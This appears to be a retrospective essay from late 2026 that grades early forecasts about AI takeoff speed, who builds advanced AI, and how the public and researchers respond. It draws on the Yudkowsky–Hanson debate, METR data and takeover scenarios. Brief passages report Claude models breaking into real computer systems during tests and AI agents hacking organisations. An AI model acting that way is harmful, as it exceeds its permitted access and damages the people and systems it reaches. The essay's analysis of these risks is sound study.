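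This is largely because some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, make the strongest open-weight models, which trail the best American models by some months. DeepSeek is probably the closest thing to the brilliant small team. It had a couple of hundred staff when its models became famous in early 2025, and it reported spending under $6 million on one model's final training run. But that figure left out earlier experiments and the cost of buying the chips, and DeepSeek's owner, a wealthy hedge fund, had bought thousands of chips before the company existed.

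### Why a handful, and not one or hundreds?

In 2008 Hanson listed factors that affect how far the winner of a technological competition pulls ahead of its rivals. Unequal resources and designs that depend on a few crucial choices widen the gap, while leaked information and shared standards narrow it. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added other factors, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input, which he thought was among the most important.

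The list explains the present industry quite well. Unequal resources keep almost everyone out, because very few organisations can pay for a data centre. Among those that can, staff change employers, researchers read the same papers, and the leading developers all use similar designs and buy chips from a few suppliers. Useful ideas rarely stay with one company for long. So far, no project has pulled far ahead of the others, which was the possibility Hanson and Yudkowsky debated.

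### How far have governments come in?

No government has taken over a leading AI company. Tomasik listed three ways a company might avoid a takeover, but none of them explains this. The companies are famous, operate mostly in the United States and China, and release new models every few months, which has given governments years of warning.

Money partly explains why companies rather than governments are building advanced AI. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion to $40 billion today. At its 2026 rate, Anthropic spends that much on compute in about a year. Altman's premise that a government would outspend the companies has failed so far. In mid-2025 the American defence department agreed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. At its full value, one of those contracts would pay for about two days of Anthropic's compute.

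Governments act as customers and regulators instead. They test some models before release, and the American government has restricted exports of AI chips to China since 2022 because of the rivalry between the two states. Tomasik hedged by writing that governments would ultimately control AI development "or at least partner closely with Google". They have partnered in a modest way. The prediction of control can't be judged yet, because "ultimately" sets no date and a government could still nationalise a company next year. But private companies have got further on their own than a reader who believed Tomasik in 2013 would have expected.

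His paper also mentions "a Wild West race among a dozen private AI developers", which he considered worse than a race between governments and which is close to what happened.

### Ten projects but not a hundred

In 2001, Yudkowsky thought humanity might survive a contest between "ten competing first-rank AI projects—but not a hundred". He was describing a world with far more computing power than AI requires. Making an AI Friendly would take up most of the programmers' effort there, so a project that skipped this work would finish first. Everyone's safety would depend on every competent project choosing not to skip it.

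Suppose each project has a 95% chance of behaving well, independently of the others. The chance that all of them behave well is about 60% with ten projects and about 0.6% with a hundred. Real companies aren't independent, because they copy each other's precautions and shortcuts, but having more competitors still creates more chances for one to cheat.

The world of 2026 is at the lower end of Yudkowsky's range. About ten projects are near the front, counting the Chinese developers, and fewer would qualify under a strict definition of "first-rank". But his claim was about whether humanity survives the arrival of superintelligence, not how many projects there would be, and it is untested because superintelligence hasn't arrived. The condition he attached hasn't clearly arisen either, since developers are short of computing power and keep buying more.

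### Has the small-team forecast failed?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, sees the forecast as evidence against Yudkowsky's judgement. AI projects now cost billions, and Christiano thinks nine people taking over the world is even less likely than it seemed during the debate with Hanson. The question now is whether a company that is already enormous could grow explosively.

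Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, defends the old scenario by saying that it concerns a kind of AI nobody has built yet. He expects that language models will never become superintelligent and that superintelligence will come from a different learning algorithm, similar to the one in the human cortex. He thinks this algorithm is fairly simple because the instructions for the whole brain fit into a small genome. He guesses that this AI could learn from scratch on something like one gaming graphics chip. He also expects it to need at most about 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence after it first does anything impressive. On this view, the fact that giant companies build today's language models is little evidence about who will build their successor.

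The argument is coherent, and the forecast could still prove right. No one has built a superintelligence, so no one can say what size of team will build the first. But the argument relies on an idea missing from the old texts. Neither the 2001 document nor the 2011 debate describes a first wave of AI that costs hundreds of billions of dollars and serves a billion people, followed by a second that fits in a basement. Byrnes also expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, like a programmer's text editor. Systems that do research-level mathematics have made both that expectation and the need for an entirely different algorithm harder to believe.

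The small-team forecast is therefore untested, though the evidence so far counts heavily against it. The institute's plan to build the first superintelligence itself was wrong as a recommendation, because it depended on good ideas mattering more than money, and that premise failed for the AI that people have built.

### What each forecast allowed governments to do

In *A question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2006), Hibbard noted that Yudkowsky wanted AI to follow a particular safe design but had contempt for any government that might enforce it. Hibbard asked whether Yudkowsky's institute intended to build AI before everyone else and take over the world before governments could react, and if not, how anyone would enforce the design.

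Which safety policies could work depends on who builds advanced AI. If the builders are unknown programmers, inspectors cannot find them, so the only options are to persuade as many of them as possible and to try to finish first. The institute's policy of selective support amounted to this. If the builders are a few corporations with enormous data centres, a government knows where they are and can demand reports, inspect them and fine them, much as Hibbard proposed when he compared AI regulation to the rules for cars and household chemicals. A government that builds AI itself is harder to restrain, because it would have to enforce the rules against its own military.

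Who builds advanced AI also affects one of Yudkowsky's main arguments against regulation. He wrote that a review board would help only if there were so many leading projects that at least one was less competent than the board. Otherwise he preferred to trust the process that gave the smartest researchers the most advanced projects. But companies now become leaders partly by raising money, and skill at raising money is no evidence that a company understands safety.

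A government can regulate a company that trains an open-weight model, but after release it can't recall the copies or watch everyone who modifies them. If Byrnes is right about the next kind of AI, tens of thousands of people and groups around the world will be able to train it once the method is known. Knowing the location of every large data centre would then help only slightly. Governments would need to watch researchers who experiment with small models and publish their code, and he thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate these researchers that the idea isn't worth discussing.

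## Were they right about how fast AI would improve itself?

The speed of takeoff determines how much time governments have to write rules, train inspectors and negotiate with each other. Yudkowsky and Hanson debated that speed in 2008. Both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive this century and make the economy grow far faster, but they disagreed about whether one project would get far ahead of the rest of the world.

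In his collected debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky predicted that one AI would shoot ahead over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". It would then quickly produce what would take humans decades, probably including molecular nanotechnology (building machines atom by atom). Hanson expected AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy to improve together, each using the others' discoveries.

### What each man assumed

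Yudkowsky's forecast had five premises:

1. Only a few deep insights separate existing programs from human-level AI, so a small team might find them.
2. A well-designed mind needs much less data and computing than a human does. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his positions from late in the debate, Yudkowsky wrote that a small pool of programmers could teach it at first. Later it could learn from a huge pool of electronic data.
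3. An AI that gets better at AI research can use the gain to get better still.
4. Its improvements stay with it, because rival AIs have different designs and can't use them.
5. Civilisation's accumulated knowledge won't hold it back for long, because an AI with the right design can quickly absorb or rediscover what it needs.

The prediction of explosive growth comes from the third premise. In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky illustrated this premise with numbers, by analogy with a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, the chain dies out after about 1,700 improvements, but if each leads to 1.0006, it keeps growing.

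But the speed also depends on how long each round takes. At 1.0006, the number of improvements per round doubles about every 1,155 rounds. That takes about 20 minutes if a round lasts a second, and more than three years if it lasts a day. An AI that needs a new training run in a large data centre for every round can't take off in hours. So Yudkowsky's argument for a fast takeoff also depended on his claim that a good design would run on modest hardware.

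Hanson challenged the forecast with a thought experiment. He asked how much evidence a venture capitalist should want before funding UberTool, a company that planned to make tools that improved its other tools, keep the best ones to itself, and stay hidden until it could "take over the world". Hanson counted no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. The winners' lead had also shrunk over time. Humans displaced their rivals almost completely, but farming and industry spread to many peoples, mainly, he thought, because information had begun to leak.

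Yudkowsky replied that farming was too low a standard, and that a project like UberTool would have to be doing something on the scale of the invention of animal brains or human brains. He also said he would distrust an UberTool whose people talked about discounted cash flow, because people who really believed in such a plan wouldn't. Both men were generalising from a handful of events, and they disagreed about which events to include.

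### The side predictions, item by item

No AI has rapidly improved itself far beyond human ability, so nobody can score the main forecast. But Yudkowsky and Hanson also made many smaller predictions. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, scores those that could be checked by 2023.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who was closer, according to 1a3orn |
|---|---|---|---|
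| Is Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky, clearly |
| Which comes first, AI or brain emulation? | AI | Emulation, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, once designs converge | Hanson, clearly |
| Do improvements to one AI help others? | Not much | Yes | Hanson, clearly |
| Which matters more, algorithms or compute? | Algorithms, by far | Compute matters a great deal | Hanson, clearly |
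| Does an AI need what humans have already written and learned? | Not much, with the right design | Yes | Unclear, perhaps Hanson |

Yudkowsky's judgment was best on Cyc. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, had concluded from his earlier program, Eurisko, that AIs needed a large base of knowledge before they could learn well. Cyc was supposed to supply that knowledge as millions of logical statements entered by hand. Yudkowsky proposed testing what a program could still do after every English name in it was replaced with a meaningless label. Deep Blue would play chess exactly as before. He thought Cyc might still understand some simple mathematics, but nothing about the real world. By 2011 Hanson had partly conceded, and today's leading models use nothing from Cyc.

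Hanson backed Cyc on the grounds that AIs learned slowly "mainly because they know so little". That reasoning has held up better than Cyc itself. Language models do contain an enormous amount of knowledge, but they learned it from text, without anyone typing it in as logic.

Yudkowsky could hardly imagine AI projects exchanging knowledge, because the ones he had seen at AGI conferences had such different designs. He thought that even two AIs with the same design would struggle to share what they learned. Each would form its own concept of an apple when it first saw one, and their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". He expected the problem to get worse for a while as AIs became more sophisticated.

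Hanson replied that most technologies start in many styles and then converge on one. Inventors once tried steam-powered cars and sent post through pneumatic tubes. AI did converge, first on neural networks and then largely on the transformer. Engineers now routinely adapt a network trained for one purpose to another. They can combine two variants of an image generator by averaging their parameters. An improvement to the transformer can help with speech, images and text at once. In 2011 Yudkowsky acknowledged that chess programmers had benefited from each other's techniques, but he kept his general view.

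Hanson's two wins on sharing should count as less than two, because both follow from the same assumption, that designs would converge. The compute item is more independent. It also matters more to the main question, because an AI that needs a data centre to improve itself would have to buy or steal one first, which takes time and is easier to notice.

1a3orn concluded that Hanson narrowly won overall, and that seems right for the side predictions. But those predictions are only indirect evidence about foom, because Yudkowsky could be wrong about how AI would reach human level and still be right about what happens afterwards.

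### Why Yudkowsky thinks he came off better

Since the debate, Yudkowsky has claimed that events favoured him. His first evidence was AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed centuries of human play after three days of playing against itself. Hanson, who had treated accumulated knowledge as the main obstacle to a sudden jump, answered that this was very weak evidence. He had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without such knowledge.

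Later game-playing programs differed in whether they learned from human games. DeepMind's StarCraft program began by imitating them. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 learned by playing against itself, so the review chose a poor example when it also cited that program as needing human data to get started.

Language models learn from human writing, which seemed to settle the question in Hanson's favor. But the way they improve has since changed. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. In this training, a model attempts problems and learns from its successes, much as AlphaGo Zero did. These models still start from human text, so Hanson was partly right, but the evidence on this question favors him less than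 it did in 2023.

Yudkowsky's other evidence was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He recalled that Hanson had expected developers to train separate systems for separate fields. GPT-3 was simpler and more general than even Yudkowsky had argued such systems would be, so he concluded that reality was "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer".

The published debate contains only part of that forecast. Yudkowsky did argue that a machine couldn't do biology research as well as a person unless it could also learn many other jobs. This has held up fairly well, since the systems that now help scientists most are general models that also write programs and answer letters. But that claim is about breadth. His nearest statement about simplicity was that a few insights separated the AI of the time from human level, which 1a3orn found hard to interpret. If it means that a simple design would go far, Yudkowsky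 was right. If it means that a few breakthroughs would produce most of the progress, Hanson was closer; Sam Altman, for example, has said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in hundreds of small ways.

Even on the reading that favours Yudkowsky, foom requires more than a general AI with a simple design. GPT-3's design was public, and competitors soon built similar models.

### Early and slow, or late and sudden?

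Two members of the circle, Carl Shulman (who worked with the Singularity Institute) and Sandberg, thought the speed of takeoff depended on when it happened. Their 2010 paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, began with an argument from Moravec, Vinge and others that brain-scale hardware would be cheap within several decades, the software would follow within about two more, and human-level AI would therefore arrive before 2060. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would happen if the software didn't follow.

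Sandberg set out the answer on his blog, in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). There are two cases:

- **Hardware is the bottleneck.** Someone builds human-level AI as soon as they can afford a large enough computer. The AI takes up nearly all of it, which leaves little room for extra copies. Any intelligence explosion then has to wait for new hardware, and at first it grows only about as fast as Moore's law.
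- **Software is the bottleneck.** Computers keep improving for decades while researchers look for the missing ideas. When they find them, hardware is far better than the AI needs. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang". The developer can immediately run many copies of the AI, or a much faster one, and the explosion may be very sharp.

Someone who thinks the software is easy should therefore expect AI early and a fairly gentle takeoff, while someone who thinks it is hard should expect AI late and a sudden takeoff. Sandberg thought it was difficult to argue coherently that AI would arrive late and take off smoothly.

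For policy, this meant that decades of disappointing research would make AI look harmless just as the surplus of hardware was making it more dangerous. Sandberg wanted institutions in place before then, including incentives to limit arms races. He mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's law, but asked who would want to do that. He also considered speeding up brain emulation so that an AI limited by hardware, or something like it, would come first.

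In 2010, the history of AI seemed to suggest that software was what limited progress. By Sandberg's figures, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but AI had not improved as radically. AI then improved rapidly when developers spent much more on hardware. The leading companies now spend as much as they can afford on training models, which resembles the case where hardware is the limit, and progress has been gradual, as the argument would predict.

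But the argument, like Moravec's and Bostrom's estimates, leaves out the computing needed for training. Training a deep learning model takes so much computing that the same machines can then run a great many copies of it. If one copy of a human-level AI needed ten H100 chips, the largest AI data centre could run about 150,000 copies at once. The company could do this on the first day if it took the machines away from its customers and its next training run. An early takeoff may therefore be less gentle than Shulman and Sandberg expected.

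### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

Researchers can now roughly measure whether AI is helping to build better AI, which nobody could do in 2008. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives models tasks that skilled people have also done. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

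The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With such an error, the true value of the 27-hour figure could be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

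Neither man forecast a smooth tenfold rise each year. That is far faster than most technologies improve, but it has gone on long enough for other companies and governments to watch it happen.

Progress has also sped up at least once for reasons that have little to do with AI improving itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in several measures around 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem in steps before answering, a method that people devised. The acceleration may be limited to subjects like programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically.

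Research involves a lot of work that nobody can check automatically, such as choosing what to try next. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reported. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research. But takeoff depends on how much faster the whole research process goes, and the share of code written by AI can easily overstate that. If writing code takes up half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instant, the researcher works at most twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before.

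METR tried to estimate this at Anthropic, with access to internal information. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the result. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, Yudkowsky's third premise.) METR estimated that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

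The cause of the acceleration is the least certain part. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration from Anthropic's benchmark scores alone but had no decisive evidence that AI was responsible. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which makes the reasoning hard for outsiders to check. It also discloses that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

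A doubling is also a formal threshold in Anthropic's safety framework. The company has to decide whether capabilities are advancing twice as fast as in any sustained period before AI contributed much, and whether automated research is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

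Other data from inside the companies suggest a slower process. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research, were too high by a factor of more than 100. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than either the extrapolations or *AI 2027* implied. But Mowshowitz puts the doubling at Anthropic several months ahead of *AI 2027*.

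Both findings can be true. An engineer who hands an AI fifty short tasks a day may get far more done, even if the AI would fail at a month-long project. That is enough to double a company's pace, but not for foom, which needs an AI that can continue the research without a person choosing the next task.

### Would the acceleration feed itself?

Researchers have modeled Yudkowsky's chain reaction with parameters they can try to estimate. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* considers what happens after AI can do all AI research, if gains come only from better software. The key parameter is *r*, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. It is lower if easy ideas run out quickly or researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work.

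If *r* is above 1, each doubling of efficiency provides enough extra research to make the next doubling come sooner. If it is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. An example shows how much this matters. Suppose the first doubling takes a month and *r* stays constant. In the simplest version of the model, a thousandfold gain, which is ten doublings, takes:

| *r* | Time for a thousandfold gain |
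|---|---|
| 0.8 | About 25 months |
| 1.0 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | About 6 months |
| 3.6 | About 2.5 months |

Davidson gave a median estimate of 1.2 for *r*, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. That implies about a 58% chance that *r* is above 1, in which case progress would accelerate. He started from 1.7 and subtracted 0.5 because he expected further gains to get harder as software improved. The model also assumes that software has some ultimate limit, and that progress slows as AI approaches it.

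Even at the top of Davidson's range, where *r* is 3.6, a takeoff within weeks would have to start quickly. For efficiency to grow a thousandfold in four weeks, the first doubling would have to take about eleven days. Developers often need weeks or months to train a single large model, but AI that could do all of a company's research might find ways to improve models without training new ones from scratch. Nobody knows how much a thousandfold gain in efficiency would increase an AI's capabilities.

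In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued by analogy with farming and chimpanzees. Researchers can now estimate *r* from the history of software. But the forecast is about a time when people no longer do most of the research, and all the data come from before then.

### What has been settled

AI capabilities rose gradually over years at many organisations, and several companies stayed within months of each other. This would have surprised someone who believed Hanson in 2008 much less than someone who believed Yudkowsky.

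| Forecast | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hanson: AI designs will converge, and improvements will spread between projects | Borne out |
| Yudkowsky: improvements to an AI will mostly stay with that AI | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky: one AI will pull far ahead of the world in weeks or hours | Untested |
| Hanson: once machines match people, growth will be spread across the economy | Untested |
| Shulman and Sandberg: AI that arrives early takes off more slowly | Untested |

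The three untested forecasts all concern what happens once AI does most AI research. Hanson's success so far is some evidence for his side, but the conditions behind it may not last. Ideas have spread partly because researchers publish papers and change jobs. But Anthropic said its redactions to METR's assessment removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". And if a company's best researcher is a model that runs only on the company's own computers, competitors can't hire it.

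### How takeoff decided the policy

Yudkowsky's view of takeoff led directly to his recommendations. His chapter in the book edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic sorted plans for reducing risk by how many people would have to cooperate for each to work.

- A **unanimous** strategy fails if even a small group refuses to take part. Giving up a technology altogether usually requires one.
- A **majoritarian** strategy needs most members of a large existing group, such as the voters in a country or the countries in the United Nations.
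- A **local** strategy needs enough talent, determination and money in one place to finish a specific task.

He thought that unanimous strategies were unworkable and that majoritarian ones sometimes worked for people who could spend decades building a movement. He usually preferred local strategies, because raising $100 million was much easier than changing world politics.

The right strategy for AI safety depends on what the first powerful AI could do. If it can't cause a catastrophe by itself, and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few bad ones, then it is enough to have a majoritarian strategy, which needs most researchers to succeed but not all. Yudkowsky suggested that laws could require researchers to publish their plans for keeping AI Friendly, an idea close to today's safety frameworks, or penalise those whose AIs did damage. Some researchers would still make mistakes,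 but humanity would survive them.

Yudkowsky described a first-mover effect, in which the first AI to pass some threshold could either wipe out humanity or stop every later AI from doing so. Only the first AI would then matter. One team would have to get it right on the first attempt, and a law that made most AIs safer wouldn't help if the first one was an exception. Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were the most probable outcome, so he chose the local strategy, in which one team would try to build a Friendly AI.

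He also described a case he considered unlikely, in which only unanimity would work. If one AI could destroy humanity despite every Friendly AI, and no AI could stop people from building more, someone would eventually build the fatal one. He compared this to dealing cards until the ace of clubs turns up.

Events have partly tested one of Yudkowsky's examples of a first-mover effect, in which an AI solves protein folding three days before its rival, develops nanotechnology six hours before it, and then disables the rival. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction of protein shapes in 2020, years before anyone had a superintelligence. DeepMind published the method the following year, other groups built similar programs, and nanotechnology of the kind he imagined did not follow. The test is only partial because Yudkowsky had in mind designing new proteins for complicated jobs, which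 is harder, and AlphaFold was a specialised tool with no plans of its own.

Yudkowsky knew he might be wrong about sharp jumps. He argued that an AI designed to stay Friendly through a sudden takeoff should also stay Friendly through a slow one, just as a bridge built for trucks can carry cars. If no jump came, people could switch to making a majority of AIs Friendly, and the technical work would still be useful.

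Neither part of this fallback has worked well. The technical work aimed at AIs whose goals would stay exactly the same through every round of self-improvement. Yudkowsky wrote in the same chapter that neural networks were opaque and that the strongest techniques of the day were basically incompatible with what he wanted. His nightmare was that researchers would end up with powerful, public methods that could not produce Friendly AI unless they redid decades of work. Neural networks did become the dominant approach, and because they are still largely opaque, much of the early work on Friendly AI did not carry over to them.

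Switching strategies also takes longer than the fallback allows. Yudkowsky himself says that a majoritarian strategy takes decades and more than one person's whole career, so people who wait to see whether takeoff is gradual before starting one will have lost those decades.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also expects takeoff to leave institutions too little time for long deliberation or trial and error. Belief in a fast takeoff led Yudkowsky away from politics, but on the paper's view it is a good reason to start on politics early, because agreements to share power and reforms of slow institutions are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion begins.

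## Did the public, scientists and companies respond as expected?

Early political work helps only if people outside a small circle take an interest, and the early writers disagreed about what that interest would lead to. Yudkowsky thought public attention would mostly do harm, while Hibbard thought AI would almost certainly be unsafe unless the public insisted on regulation. Most AI researchers saw little to worry about.

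### Did the public panic?

In his 2001 design document, Yudkowsky wrote that the most probable cause of public disapproval of AI was "a technophobic panic reaction". People would imagine machines with human vices, such as a desire to dominate, and politicians would adopt unworkable policies in response. The public would disapprove of Friendly AI research too, and misinformation had "a good chance of peaking at the worst possible time".

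In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) also expected the public to be afraid, but thought the fear would be useful. He predicted little political interest until machines showed real intelligence, which he thought was decades away. Once machines began to surprise people, he expected a public raised on science fiction to be frightened and politicians to act.

Polls support Hibbard on the timing, since public concern about AI rose sharply when machines surprised people and then levelled off. The Pew Research Center regularly asks American adults whether the growing use of AI makes them more excited or more concerned. In December 2022, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, 38% were more concerned than excited, about the same as a year earlier. That share was 52% by the following summer and 50% in 2025.

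That doesn't look much like panic, and more than a billion people now use the technology. Among people who told Pew that AI's risks were high, the most common reason was that it would weaken human skills and relationships. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. Both polls were taken before AI agents hacked several organisations in 2026, so concern may be higher now.

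The forecast about misinformation is too vague to score, because Yudkowsky didn't say how to measure it or when it would be worst. He expected misinformation to exaggerate the danger, but some has played the danger down. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests, Anthropic told Congress that the cause was a misconfiguration and that the incidents weren't evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from this account, according to a list of complaints reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

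### The advocates who weren't supposed to exist

Yudkowsky thought opponents of AI would do less damage if they understood that an AI need not have human psychology and warned only about realistic dangers. But he thought it "spectacularly unlikely" that such a group would exist.

Several groups now campaign for limits on advanced AI, including the Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014. Its article *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains recursive self-improvement to general readers much as Good did, and argues that people can still choose not to take AI development to that point.

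The clearest counterexample is Yudkowsky's own institute, MIRI, which made public communication its main work in 2024. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published a bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt.

Yudkowsky's passage is about people who campaign against AI, and on that reading he was badly wrong. In his defence, he was writing about "antitechnology" groups, and these organisations like most technology. In 2001 nearly everyone who had thought hard about superintelligence wanted to build it, and he doesn't seem to have considered that some of them, himself included, might change their minds.

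In 2006, Hibbard complained that none of the speakers at that year's Singularity Summit seemed likely to argue for regulating AI. He wrote that effective regulation needed "a widespread public movement like the environmental and consumer safety movements".

There is no mass movement for AI safety yet. About 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in 1970, and AI protests have drawn far fewer people. Professional staff, researchers and people who sign open letters do most of the campaigning. Some governments have passed AI safety laws anyway, so some regulation is possible without a mass movement, but whether effective regulation requires one is untested.

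### What AI researchers believed in 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, set up a panel on AI's long-term future. He and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired it. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Tom Mitchell, who wrote a standard textbook on machine learning; Sebastian Thrun, whose driverless car had won a desert race in 2005; and Andrew Ng, who was already training neural networks on graphics chips. Nobody from the Singularity Institute took part.

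One group studied long-term outcomes, another nearer problems, and a third ethics and law. Nineteen members met for a weekend in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering. The chairs liked the symbolism but thought the situations were very different. The biologists had recently paused some of their experiments, whereas AI researchers found their field's progress rather disappointing.

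*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, an interim report by Horvitz and Selman (2009), described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The panel's long-term group wanted to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, explain why scientists felt comfortable, and turn attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

The panel qualified its scepticism. Its members agreed that more research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted to define "intelligence explosion" more precisely and study how likely one was. But the interim report contains almost no argument for the scepticism. A 2012 book on the singularity reprinted the report, still as an interim report, with replies. One reply predicted that more and more people would work on the subject, "mostly for happy reasons".

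The philosopher David Thorstad later made a fuller case for the panel's view in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He argues that rapid growth often levels off, and cites a 1960 model that predicted an infinite human population by 2026. He also argues that good ideas get harder to find. Chip research was only about an eighteenth as productive in 2014 as in 1971, so the industry had to spend far more on it to keep Moore's law going.

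That is a serious but not decisive reason to doubt an explosion. Davidson's *r* already allows for ideas getting harder to find, and his median estimate is still slightly above 1. If AI does the research, the number of researchers could also grow much faster than it did in the chip industry. The panel's forecast is therefore untested, like Yudkowsky's.

### How the scientists changed their minds

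The advice to reassure the public came to look mistaken. In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides from about five years later, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency, and that warnings had come from outside the field and seemed "too alarmist". He said a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear. Selman took the success of deep learning as evidence for Moravec's view that hardware had been the obstacle. He admitted that the field hadn't predicted this success and that many researchers had given up on neural networks.

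Selman's slides also questioned whether machines would acquire common sense, a sensible doubt that quickly went out of date. He gave an example from Oren Etzioni, another member of the panel. A machine reads that a large ball crashed through a table because it was made of Styrofoam, and has to work out whether "it" means the ball or the table. Language models now answer such questions easily.

In 2015 both chairs signed an open letter calling for research to keep AI beneficial. The same year, however, Ng compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

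The most prominent converts came from deep learning. Geoffrey Hinton, who led the AlexNet team and later won a Nobel Prize, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. That year he and Yoshua Bengio, with whom he had shared the Turing Award, signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton and Bengio, still thinks such fears are misplaced.

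Ordinary researchers are less worried than Hinton but much more worried than the panel was. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published AI papers. The median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5%. A scientist could call 5% a "low likelihood", but would be unlikely to use it to reassure the public.

The profession's scepticism has partly shifted to whether current methods will lead to AGI. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reports that a new AAAI panel in 2025 found widespread doubt that they would. Models have since reached research-level mathematics with methods that are mostly extensions of the ones these researchers doubted.

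The 2009 panel was much better at forecasting smaller dangers. Its members warned that criminals and hostile governments might build malware that learned about its victims and acted in secret, though they knew of no such case. They also worried about machines that "appear to care and nurture" without having feelings. Criminals now use AI in cyberattacks, and chatbot companions are a large business. The panel could foresee these problems by considering what people would do with slightly better versions of existing technology, without a theory of superintelligence.

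### Pressure without laws

Yudkowsky preferred informal pressure on developers to formal rules. He wrote that a list of design features, test problems and performance metrics could help people judge whether a project was succeeding at Friendliness, although it shouldn't be their only tool. Much of AI safety now fits this description fairly well.

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. The frameworks have had some effect. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI paused parts of the development of a model called Astra in August after internal tests put it above the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

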